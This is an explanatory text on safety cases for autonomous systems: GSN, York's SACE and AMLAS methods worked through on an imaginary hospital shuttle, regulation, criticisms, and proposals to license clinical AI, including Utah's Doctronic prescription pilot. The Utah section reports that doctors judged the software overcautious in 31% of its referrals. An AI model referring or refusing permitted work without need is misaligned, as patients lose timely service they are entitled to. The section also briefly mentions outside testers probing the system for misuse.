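Engineers agree more about how to set out a safety case than about how much evidence it needs. The example in this section is an imaginary driverless shuttle that carries patients and visitors around a hospital site and must stop for people at a crossing between the car park and the outpatient clinic. Its figures are illustrative, but engineers use the same methods on real machines.

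### Goal Structuring Notation

A safety case may run to hundreds of pages, which makes it hard to see which test result supports which claim. In the early 1990s, engineers at the University of York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram that shows these links. The Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six main elements:

- A *goal* is a claim, such as "The shuttle stops for people at the crossing".
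- A *strategy* explains how smaller goals together support a larger one.
- A *solution* is a reference to evidence, such as a report on brake tests.
- A *context* gives information that readers need to interpret a claim, such as a map of the site.
- An *assumption* is a statement that the authors deliberately leave unsupported.
- A *justification* gives the authors' reason for choosing a particular goal or strategy.

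A safety case has one claim at the top, which is divided into smaller claims until evidence can support each of the smallest directly. The arrows connecting the elements may not form a loop, so no claim can support itself, even indirectly. A context applies to everything beneath the claim it is attached to. For example, if the top claim is about wet roads on a hospital site, a brake test on a dry racetrack is not enough by itself.

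In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), placing two goals under a third means claiming that the two are enough to establish it. That claim is often the best place to look for a mistake. For example, "The shuttle detects people" and "The brakes work" may look sufficient for "The shuttle stops for people", but they leave out the software that decides when to brake. The Assurance Case Working Group warns that GSN documents an argument but does not make it true. Its main benefit is that readers can see what the argument relies on, and so where to object.

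### SACE, for the whole system

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) describe York's method for building a safety case for a whole autonomous system in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. SACE has eight stages, which engineers carry out alongside their ordinary safety work because, as McDermid and colleagues argue, autonomy adds to existing safety processes without replacing them.

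| Stage | Takes in | Produces | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Concept of the system | What the system does by itself, its operating domain, and the scenarios it will meet there | This context completely and correctly defines where the system must be safe |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Operating domain and scenarios | Analysis of the system's decisions, and a checked list of hazardous scenarios | The engineers have identified all the hazardous scenarios |
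| 3. Safe operating concept | Hazardous scenarios, operating context, and a definition of "sufficiently safe" | Safety requirements for the whole system, and any reduced operating domains | Meeting these requirements sufficiently controls every hazardous scenario |
| 4. Safety requirements | Requirements from the level above, and the design at this level | Requirements for each part | The detailed requirements preserve the intent of the broader ones |
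| 5. Design | Requirements and design process for this level | A design, with reasons for the main decisions and a review | The design makes it possible to meet the requirements |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Design and operating domain | Safety analysis, followed by design changes, new requirements or tighter limits on use | The engineers have acceptably managed the dangerous ways the design could fail |
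| 7. Operation outside the domain | Operating domain, conditions beyond it, ways of crossing its boundary, and the risks that stakeholders accept | A way to recognise the boundary, and a tested strategy for minimising risk beyond it | The system stays sufficiently safe outside its domain |
| 8. Verification | Operating context and safety requirements | Verification strategy, plan, log and results | The evidence shows that the system meets each requirement |

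Engineers usually repeat the stages, since a design decision in stage 5 may create a hazard that nobody could have listed in stage 2. Other industries can adapt the method. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024), for example, builds on it to assess railway systems that are still concepts.

#### The operating domain and two hazardous scenarios

The shuttle's makers begin by stating its operating domain:

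- **Route:** a 1.2-kilometre loop of private road with one marked crossing, 3 metres wide
- **Speed:** up to 5 metres per second (18 km/h)
- **Conditions:** 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., with street lighting after dusk; dry or wet roads, but no ice, snow or thick fog
- **People:** adults, children, wheelchair users, people with walking frames or drip stands, and staff pushing beds
- **Traffic:** cars, vans, bicycles and ambulances

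Hawkins and colleagues point out that if a shuttle's domain listed only "people", its makers could overlook important differences between children and adults. However, too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can analyse.

In stage 2, the engineers take each decision the shuttle makes and compare what is really at the crossing with what is in the shuttle's world model:

| Person at the crossing? | Person in the world model? | Decision | Result |
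|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Stop | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Keep going | The shuttle may hit the person |
| Yes | No | Keep going | The shuttle may hit the person |
| No | Yes | Brake hard | A passenger may fall |
| No | No | Keep going | Safe |

SACE describes a hazardous scenario by what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it makes. Two scenarios follow from the table:

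- **Failure to stop:** the shuttle is approaching the crossing, someone is on it or about to step onto it, and the shuttle keeps going.
- **Needless hard stop:** the shuttle is approaching the crossing, nobody is near it, and the shuttle brakes hard.

Neither description includes the world model, because an error there is only one possible cause. Reducing one hazard can also increase the other. If engineers make the detector more sensitive to people, the shuttle will miss fewer of them but brake more often for shadows.

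#### Stopping distance and detection range

In stage 3, the engineers write requirements for the shuttle as a whole. One is that it must stop 2 metres before the crossing if anyone is on it or could get in the shuttle's way. To find out how early the shuttle must detect people, they first calculate its stopping distance:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The reaction time is 1 second: 0.5 seconds to collect five camera images, 0.2 seconds to process them and 0.3 seconds for the brakes to take hold. The normal deceleration is 2.5 metres per second per second, which the makers judge gentle enough for a standing passenger. At 5 metres per second:

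- distance covered before the brakes take hold: 5 × 1 = 5 metres
- distance covered while braking: 5² ÷ (2 × 2.5) = 5 metres
- stopping distance: 10 metres

At 30 km/h, the same shuttle would need about 22 metres.

The engineers add the 2-metre gap and another metre for error in the shuttle's estimate of its position, so the shuttle must begin to react at least 13 metres before the crossing. It must also detect people on the pavement, because they may run into the road. If the shuttle doesn't stop, it has to travel 13 metres to the crossing, 3 metres across it and another 5 metres, its own length, before its rear is clear. Travelling these 21 metres takes 4.2 seconds.

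A child running at 3 metres per second covers 12.6 metres in that time. When the shuttle must react, the child could therefore be 12.6 metres to one side and 16 metres ahead, at the far edge of the crossing. The distance from the shuttle to the child is then √(16² + 12.6²), or about 20.4 metres. The engineers round this up and require the shuttle to detect people at 21 metres. For an adult walking at 1.5 metres per second, about 17 metres would be enough.

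These figures are reliable only if the assumptions behind them hold, and Hawkins and colleagues want engineers to check those assumptions and record them in the safety case. If wet leaves halved the braking rate, the stopping distance would rise from 10 to 15 metres. A van parked beside the crossing could hide a child at any range, so the hospital must also ban parking there.

The engineers may also define a *reduced operating domain* for use after a fault. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a shuttle whose long-range sensors have failed carries its passengers to safety at low speed, using only its short-range sensors. At 1 metre per second, the hospital shuttle could stop in 1.2 metres.

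#### Sharing out the risk

SACE requires a definition of "sufficiently safe" but doesn't supply one. Suppose that the hospital decides to accept one failure to stop in 100 years, and that the shuttle meets someone at the crossing 10,000 times a year. The shuttle may then fail to stop in no more than one encounter in a million. In stage 4, the engineers share out this risk budget among the parts of the shuttle:

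| Part | Failures allowed per 10 million encounters |
|---|---|
| Detecting the person | 8 |
| Deciding to brake | 1 |
| Braking | 1 |
| Total | 10 |

Detection gets the largest share because it is the hardest to make reliable. The makers could fit two separate braking systems. If each failed once in 4,000 attempts and the failures were independent, both would fail once in 16 million attempts.

A learned component that finds people in camera images is very unlikely to meet the detection budget by itself. Adler and Klaes (2022) report in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that models for common classification tasks generally misclassify between one in ten and one in a thousand cases. The shuttle's designers therefore add a laser scanner in stage 5, with conventional software that reports any sizeable object near the crossing.

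Two sensors may give much less protection when some of their failures share a cause. Suppose the camera system misses a person throughout one approach in 2,000, and the scanner misses one in 1,000. If these failures are independent, both systems miss the same person once in 2 million approaches, or 5 times in 10 million, which is within the budget of 8. But if 1% of the camera system's misses have a cause, such as heavy spray, that also makes the scanner miss the person, both systems fail together about 55 times in 10 million. To stay within budget, no more than about 6 in 10,000 of the camera system's misses may have a shared cause.

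#### Failures, boundaries and tests

In stage 6, the engineers look for ways the chosen design could fail dangerously. One technique uses guide words to prompt ideas. For the shuttle's detector, "part of" might suggest that it finds a nurse but not the wheelchair she is pushing, and "other than" might suggest that it classifies an occupied bed as a parked trolley. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a shuttle whose cameras work badly in strong, low sunlight, so it might drive too close to a footpath. After changing a design to deal with such a failure, engineers must repeat the analysis in case the change has introduced another.

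Stage 7 covers what happens outside the operating domain. The hospital shuttle can't detect ice directly, so its makers might suspend the service whenever the air temperature falls below 3°C. They must also decide what the shuttle should do if conditions change during a journey. Stopping immediately could block an ambulance, so they might have the shuttle drive slowly to the nearest lay-by. A remote operator could not take over quickly enough to prevent an accident at the crossing. Hawkins and colleagues cite findings that a driver takes around 35 seconds to regain stable steering control of an autonomous car, and in that time the shuttle would travel 175 metres.

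In stage 8, the engineers check whether the shuttle meets its requirements. Tests on the hospital road use the real machine in its real surroundings but cover only a small sample of situations. Simulation can cover many more, including dangerous ones, if the simulated road is realistic enough. A mathematical proof covers every case in a model of the shuttle, but the model may differ from the shuttle. Hawkins and colleagues advise using proofs only together with tests.

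### AMLAS, for learned components

SACE does not cover the development of individual components. For components that depend on machine learning, York has a companion method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out its six stages in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. They designed the method mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before entering service, such as the shuttle's camera system.

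| Stage | Takes in | Produces | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements, and descriptions of the surroundings, system and component | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets these requirements in the defined surroundings |
| 2. Model requirements | The component's requirements | Measurable requirements for the model's performance and robustness | The measurable requirements capture the component's requirements, and the model meets them |
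| 3. Data | Model requirements | Data requirements and separate data for development, internal tests and verification | The data are good enough to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Learning | Model requirements, development data and internal test data | A trained model, a log of decisions and internal test results | The developers chose, trained and tested the model appropriately |
| 5. Verification | Model, its requirements and the verification data | Independent results and a log of how the team obtained them | The model meets each requirement on data its developers haven't seen |
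| 6. Deployment | Model, system requirements and operating scenarios | A log of expected errors, and results from tests in the complete system | The component still meets its requirements once it is part of the system and in use |

The hardest step may be turning a requirement about people into one about a model's output. Hawkins and colleagues start from a requirement that a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or near it. They then give measurable requirements from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi, 2020). For example, the model must place certain features within 5 pixels of their true position and detect any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93.

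An accuracy figure can mislead when most images contain no people. If only 5% of the shuttle's images contained a person, a model that never reported anyone would be 95% accurate. The makers should therefore set separate limits for missed people and false alarms. Hawkins and colleagues also warn against relying on a single measure, and note that some errors are more dangerous than others. For example, misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is worse than misreading it as 30 mph.

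The shuttle's camera system is allowed to miss a person on one approach in 2,000, but it is also unclear how accuracy on single images relates to that limit. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system that takes the majority result from several images to compensate for errors. If a model is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority result from five images is right 94% of the time. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, since whatever hides a child in one image will probably hide her in the next. The makers therefore need to measure how often the system misses someone over a complete approach.

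In stage 3, the engineers specify what the training and test data must contain. Images for the shuttle should come from the height of its cameras and include wheelchairs, drip stands, rain and dusk. Hawkins and colleagues give two examples of how easily data can have gaps. For a system that recognises 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction produce 16,856 combinations to cover. For a model that predicts kidney failure, 93.6% of the training data came from men, although doctors would use it for women too.

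The labels on the data can also be wrong. In a study of retinal images that Hawkins and colleagues cite, a model's errors fell by 30% when the researchers replaced labels based on a majority vote of three specialists with labels that the same specialists had agreed on through discussion. The model had not changed, so some of its apparent errors had been errors in the original labels.

The verification team in stage 5 tries to make the model fail, and keeps its data hidden from the developers so that they can't tune the model to pass. For the shuttle, 6,000 independent test approaches without a miss would give 95% confidence that the camera system misses no more than one person in 2,000. The approaches would have to represent the people and conditions on the site, so 6,000 runs past the same dummy would not justify that claim. Mathematical proofs may be less useful here. The team might be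 able to prove that a model gives the same answer for one image if no pixel changes by more than a small amount, but this would be little evidence of how the model will perform in the rain.

Finally, in stage 6, the engineers install the model in the shuttle and check that it still works as expected. A model that passed every test on a powerful computer may run more slowly on the shuttle's own. An extra delay of 0.2 seconds would add a metre to the stopping distance.

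Engineers have applied AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), for example, presents a safety case for the learned component of an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. It notes that applying AMLAS to one component produces 34 pieces of safety evidence and documentation.

### The shuttle's argument written out

Put together, the argument for the shuttle might look like this, with the GSN solutions labelled as evidence:

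- **Goal 1:** The shuttle is acceptably safe at the crossing on this hospital site.
  - **Context:** The stated operating domain. "Acceptably safe" means at most one failure to stop per million encounters and one needless hard stop per 10,000 approaches.
  - **Strategy:** Argue over each hazardous scenario inside the domain, then over operation outside it.
  - **Goal 2:** The shuttle stops for anyone who is on the crossing or could get in its way.
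    - **Assumption:** Nobody approaches the crossing faster than 3 metres per second.
    - **Strategy:** Argue over detection, decision and braking.
    - **Goal 3:** The shuttle detects people at 21 metres and misses at most 8 in 10 million.
      - **Goal 4:** The camera system misses at most one person in 2,000.
        - **Evidence:** AMLAS records, and 6,000 varied test approaches without a miss.
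      - **Goal 5:** The laser scanner misses at most one person in 1,000.
        - **Evidence:** 3,000 varied test approaches without a miss.
      - **Goal 6:** At most 6 in 10,000 of the camera system's misses have a cause that also defeats the scanner.
        - **Evidence:** Analysis of shared causes, tests in spray and low sun, and inspections to confirm that nobody parks beside the crossing.
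    - **Goal 7:** The software fails to order braking at most once in 10 million encounters.
      - **Evidence:** Proof of the braking rule, code review and simulation.
    - **Goal 8:** The shuttle stops within 10 metres and fails to do so at most once in 10 million encounters.
      - **Evidence:** Timing tests, brake tests with a full load on wet roads, analysis of shared brake faults, and maintenance records.
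  - **Goal 9:** The shuttle makes at most one needless hard stop per 10,000 approaches.
    - **Evidence:** Logs of 30,000 trial approaches, with a safety driver aboard, without a needless hard stop.
  - **Goal 10:** The shuttle stays acceptably safe if it leaves its operating domain.
    - **Evidence:** Tests of the temperature limit and of the crawl to a lay-by.

The layout makes some weaknesses easy to find. A cyclist or a teenager on a scooter could easily exceed 3 metres per second, so the assumption under Goal 2 is false for some of the people the shuttle will meet. The makers would have to extend the detection range, lower the shuttle's speed or keep cyclists off the crossing.

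Goal 6 is a more serious problem. To confirm it by testing alone, the makers would need to examine about 5,000 of the camera system's misses and find that none had a cause that would also make the scanner miss. At one miss in 2,000 approaches, that would take 10 million approaches. In practice, this claim and the top-level figure of one in a million would depend heavily on engineers' judgement about what could make both sensors miss.

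### What standards and the law ask for

Under the older safety standards that Adler and Klaes discuss, engineers assess how dangerous a failure would be, assign the function a *safety integrity level*, and look up suitable measures for that level in a table. The tables for software assume that programmers write the rules. Adler and Klaes doubt that new tables for machine learning would solve the problem, because the standards never specify how effective the existing software measures have to be, so there is no figure for the new measures to match. At the highest level, the target for a safety function is one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 uses, which is well beyond what typical learned components achieve. Adler and Klaes propose that engineers instead choose measures for each system and use an assurance case to argue that these are sufficient.

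Two newer documents take this approach. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case and lists topics the case must cover. It doesn't prescribe a design or set a maximum accident rate. ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and calls for an argument, supported by evidence, that the AI parts are safe enough. Neither document is a law, though a regulator or customer may ask a company to follow it.

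The EU's new Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive in January 2027. The directive requires that software faults do not create hazards, but Adler and Klaes found that the supporting standards consider only conventional programming. Makers could therefore hardly show that a safety function based on machine learning complied, so a machine might stay off the market even if it would make work safer. The new regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. Lawyers may disagree about whether that includes a model that stops learning before it enters service. The regulation also requires a risk assessment and technical documentation, but not a safety case as such. It excludes vehicles that fall under EU road-vehicle approval, so it is likely to matter more for a robot that carries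 linen through the hospital's corridors than for cars.

### Criticisms and replies

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and left many hazards unresolved. It also missed the danger that probably destroyed the aircraft, fuel leaking near a hot pipe. Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

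Haddon-Cave also criticised how engineers used GSN. Because a diagram begins with the claim that the system is acceptably safe, he thought it could become a "self-fulfilling prophesy". He complained that consultants produced charts yards long that did little to help anyone think. Ibrahim Habli and his York colleague Tim Kelly had already warned in 2007 against mistaking the diagram for the safety case. They compared the diagram to Magritte's painting of a pipe, which is only an image of one.

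In 2011, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the related criticism that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. This is known as confirmation bias. The shuttle's makers, for example, could record thousands of successful stops in good weather without thinking to test whether it stops for a patient in a grey blanket at dusk. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a good hazard analysis. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias among the main criticisms of safety cases. Others are that engineers get too little guidance on building effective arguments and that safety cases express uncertainty badly.

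Habli and colleagues concede that there is no conclusive evidence that safety cases work. Their effect on accidents is hard to measure because governments have usually introduced them along with other reforms. After the Piper Alpha disaster, for example, Britain introduced safety cases for offshore installations and also gave responsibility for offshore safety to a different regulator, so a later fall in accidents would not show which change had worked.

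One way supporters of safety cases have tried to deal with bias is independent review. SACE requires someone other than the designers to review the design, and suggests using a different organisation when the risk is high. Independent review can still fail. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had not checked the work properly. Reviewers need enough time, expertise and authority to reject a case.

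Another remedy is to make the search for contrary evidence part of the method. The 2021 version of the GSN standard added symbols for counter-arguments, so a reviewer can attach an objection to the claim it challenges. For the shuttle, someone might attach "All the test dummies were standing" to Goal 4. The makers would then have to answer the objection, run more tests or weaken the claim.

The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed this idea further in Assurance 2.0, introduced in 2020. They call a reason for doubting part of an argument a *defeater*. Authors should search for defeaters, record them, and either refute them or openly accept them as residual risks. The aim is an "indefeasible" case, one whose authors have searched thoroughly enough to be confident that no new information would overturn the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby also want each step of reasoning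 to be logically valid, with any extra conditions stated. The shuttle's makers would need to add the claim that the test track and the hospital are similar enough before they could infer "The detector works at the hospital" from "The detector works on the test track."

In Assurance 2.0, the value of a piece of evidence also depends on how well it distinguishes a true claim from a false one. Suppose a good detector always finds a dummy in a bright jacket at noon, and a bad one finds it 95% of the time. A pass is then only 1.05 times as likely from the good detector as from the bad one, so it provides little evidence that a detector is good. If a good detector finds a wheelchair user at dusk 95% of the time and a bad one only 20%, a pass is 4.75 times as likely from the good detector. One hard test may therefore provide more evidence than many easy ones, although someone still has to estimate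 how a bad detector would perform.

These changes should make false claims harder to overlook if the people who write and review the safety case want to find them. The effect of the changes on accidents is as uncertain as that of ordinary safety cases.

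## The view that machines should be licensed as people are

A safety case suits a shuttle that does one job on one stretch of road better than it suits a general-purpose model. A hospital could ask the same model to read a blood test, adjust a dose of antibiotics and answer a patient's questions, and writing a separate argument for everything it might do could take years. Governments had the same difficulty with doctors, and they license them after exams and supervised practice instead of approving each doctor disease by disease.

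Supporters of licensing would treat machines much as human professionals are treated. Their case is strongest when they present the licence as a set of safeguards, because each makes up for a weakness in another. An exam covers only some of the work, but supervisors can catch some of the problems it misses. A limited scope of practice reduces the harm from mistakes that supervisors also miss, and regular renewal lets an authority check whether performance has slipped.

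### Driving tests for cars

Sivak and Schoettle proposed a licensing test for driverless cars in 2015. They argued partly that manufacturers use different sensors, maps and software, so their cars will vary in how well they drive, as people do. A regulator can therefore learn little about one make from another's good result. According to the University of Michigan, they also thought that cars of the time might fail to recognise a flooded road or a fallen power line.

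Sivak and Schoettle saw no point in giving a beginner's licence to a car without the equipment for snow, since it would gain nothing from practice in sunshine, but they did see a use for a restricted licence. If a manufacturer was confident in its car everywhere except at night and in snow, the car could take a test covering the remaining conditions and receive a provisional licence that excluded those two. Once the manufacturer had improved the hardware or software, the updated car could take an unrestricted test.

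Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's test centre for driverless vehicles, called in 2024 for a national test for them. Krisher (2024), in *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans*, lists some of the skills Liu wanted tested: turning left across traffic without a green arrow, halting at a stop sign, and giving way to a small pedestrian. American companies were certifying their own cars, whereas outside bodies already tested cars in Europe and China. Liu argued that a company ready to deploy its cars widely should find a basic test easy, so the test would not hold companies back. He accepted that no test could prevent every crash.

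The test that Liu's group developed has two parts. In the first, the car faces staged situations, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. In the second, it drives among simulated vehicles that behave like real traffic, and the testers estimate how often it would crash. In 2025 the group reported results for Autoware, a freely available driving program. It passed 6 of the 14 staged situations, and its estimated crash rate per mile was about 1,000 times that of the average human driver. A test like this can clearly screen out unsafe driving programs, but it is harder to say what passing it would prove.

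Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks that passing a road test would prove very little about a driverless car. He argues that a human driving licence depends as much on being at least sixteen as on passing the test. A twelve-year-old who drives well and knows every rule still can't get a learner's permit, because the age limit is a proxy for maturity, which the test doesn't measure. A mature driver notices when something is wrong, gets the car to a safe place after a breakdown, improvises when something strange happens and makes allowances for other people's mistakes. Koopman points out that a driverless car can avoid stupid choices, such as driving drunk, and still lack good judgement.

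A short acceptance test can show that software is dangerous, but not that it is safe. For other life-critical software, engineers therefore also look at how carefully its makers designed and checked it. Koopman would ask a car manufacturer for evidence of engineering rigour before its car got even a learner's permit. He treats a good engineering process as the machine's equivalent of turning sixteen.

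Supporters of licensing have a good reply to the first half of this objection. States use age as a crude measure of maturity partly because they can't watch every teenager drive for a thousand hours, but they could watch a machine for that long. If good judgement makes driving safer, it should show in how the car behaves over months of supervised driving through fog, roadworks and Friday-night traffic. The Ohio figures also suggest that age isn't the only factor, since drivers licensed at sixteen crashed less than those licensed at eighteen.

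Engineering rigour is a stand-in too, since a careful company can follow every recommended process and still build a car that fails to detect a child. But the emergencies that most call for maturity are so rare that a supervised trial may include none of them, which makes Koopman's demand hard to dismiss. The best response is probably to make it part of the licence. Medical boards require a medical degree as well as exam results, and a regulator could likewise ask for evidence of how engineers designed and checked a car before letting it take the test. Such a licence would already require much of what goes into a safety case.

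### Approval for a single task

Medical regulators already approve machines as devices, each with a stated purpose. One example is IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, which checks photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it to do this without a clinician interpreting the images, making it the first AI system the agency had authorised to work this way. Its output is either a referral to an eye specialist or a recommendation to retest in a year.

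The trial behind the decision recruited 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care clinics. Clinic staff took the photographs, and specialists elsewhere graded more detailed images of the same eyes. Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, and his colleagues reported that the software detected 87.2% of people with more than mild disease and cleared 90.7% of those without it. They had set targets of 85% and 82.5% in advance. The FDA authorised the software only for adults aged 22 or over with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with one model of camera.

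This kind of approval works because the task has a right answer that specialists can supply, and because the task stays the same from one patient to the next. A general-purpose model may perform dozens of tasks. Testing 40 tasks this way would take 40 trials and 36,000 patients, and the developer might well replace the model before the last trial finished. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, adds that it is unclear which company should answer to the regulator when one builds a model, another adapts it and others supply plug-ins. According to Bressman, as of April 2026 the FDA had not authorised any generative AI models, which produce text or other content.

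### Licences for clinical software

In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), Eric Bressman, Carmel Shachar, Ariel Stern and Ateev Mehrotra proposed licensing such models the way states license doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The last two are useful precedents because they often work under agreements with a supervising doctor, so a licence need not mean full independence.

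As Penn LDI describes the plan, a system would first pass tests of set competencies and then work under supervision at accredited centres, in a kind of residency. Its licence would specify which functions it may perform, for which patients, and with how much independence. Each health system would decide which of those functions to allow locally, much as hospitals grant surgeons privileges for particular operations. The software would take updated tests every year, and a board would review its performance with patients.

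*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), by Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, applies the idea to systems that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. Bergman argues that tools which only help existing doctors work faster cannot make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians. In an interview with Penn LDI, he explains how a model might earn a licence to provide primary care at a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors:

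1. **Examination.** The model must score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialist exams.
2. **Supervised deployment.** The model works in the clinic while human clinicians review its cases, until it has performed adequately with a set number of patients.
3. **Limited licence.** The model may then do specified work in that setting. For example, it might take patients' histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. It must hand over any case that looks serious or falls outside its scope.
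4. **Renewal.** The licence lasts one or two years, with monitoring throughout.

The exam is probably the weakest of these steps, since a high mark is unlikely to mean the same for a machine as for a medical student. Bressman, who favours licensing, wrote in April 2026 that passing a board-style exam was no longer a meaningful benchmark.

The later steps provide evidence about the actual job. Bergman thinks officials are wrong to focus on reviewing a model in general, because the risk to patients depends on how and where someone deploys it. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns hospitals when a patient may be developing sepsis, to show that a vendor's good results may not carry over to another hospital's patients. He wants every health system to measure outcomes among its own patients.

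Bergman and his co-authors want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, which would certify systems nationally and charge developers for certification. States could still make rules about scope and supervision. Bressman and his co-authors would also prefer a federal board but would leave parts of the work to the FDA and the state medical boards.

### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026, Utah began something similar, a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so Utah used a "regulatory sandbox", which lets officials suspend certain rules for a company while they study its product. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) quotes Bressman's view that this amounts to "giving something that is not human a medical license".

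#### Terms and stages

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the software may renew a Utah resident's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Despite the title, both sides signed the agreement in October 2025. The software may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance, and it may renew only drugs on a fixed list. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* puts the list at 191 drugs, including contraceptives and psychiatric medicines but no injections. Most are fairly safe, but the original list also included blood thinners such as apixaban, which can cause serious bleeding in patients who shouldn't take them.

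To use the service, a patient proves who they are and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database. It then asks whether the drug is working, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests the drug requires. If nothing raises a concern, it approves the renewal. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

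The agreement reduces doctors' involvement over three phases. The last column below, which is not part of the agreement, gives the highest rate of harmful decisions consistent, at 95% confidence, with the doctors finding none.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review | Highest rate consistent with a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it | About 1 in 80 |
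| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | About 1 in 330 |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Depends on the number of patients |

Even a perfect record in the second phase would therefore leave considerable doubt. If the true rate of harmful decisions were 1 in 330, a service that renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year would make about 300 of them.

The agreement lists what the company must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no pass mark. Utah was stricter with its second pilot, in which Legion Health's software renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with the software on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

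Doctronic's software did not have to pass an entrance exam either. In its application, the company cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Those results are mainly evidence about how the software handles new complaints, which is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug.

#### Results so far

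In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's own doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the recommendations the first didn't agree with, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate. The software referred the remaining 28% of requests to doctors, who considered it overcautious in 31% of the referrals they assessed.

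Out of 100 requests, the first doctor would question six or seven of the renewals that the software recommended, and about two would satisfy neither doctor. Eight or nine others would go to a doctor unnecessarily. Most of the apparent mistakes were therefore overcautious ones, which caused patients some inconvenience but were unlikely to hurt them.

The 97% figure is probably too favourable. The second doctor saw only the renewals the first had questioned, so the extra review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A second review of the renewals the first doctor had accepted might also have found problems. Neither 91% nor 97% would have met the standard Utah set for Legion, although Legion's software handles a different range of drugs.

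A more serious difficulty is that the doctors judged each renewal from information that the software had gathered. If a patient doesn't mention that her kidneys have begun to fail, that fact is missing from both the software's assessment and the doctor's check, and both reach the same wrong conclusion. The hospital shuttle had the same problem when heavy spray made its camera and scanner fail together.

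The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addresses part of this problem by considering whether to make the pilot conditional on access to patients' existing health records. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's medical board, lists stronger records requirements among the changes to the pilot and also mentions the removal of one drug from the list and an outside check of the company's data.

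There is little evidence yet about the system's effect on patients' health. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

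#### Criticism from doctors

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had begun. In April it called for an immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They argued that renewing a prescription is more than clerical work, because a doctor should also reconsider the dose, look for side effects and check that the drug still works. Without this review, a patient may stay on a poor treatment for years. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, had made a similar complaint to Fortune (2026) in January, saying that medicine also requires "judgment, context, and accountability".

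The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan beforehand, and that patients still had to see a doctor at regular intervals. Doctronic's application also points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If that is the usual alternative, software that asks about side effects every time could be an improvement, though the published results don't test this.

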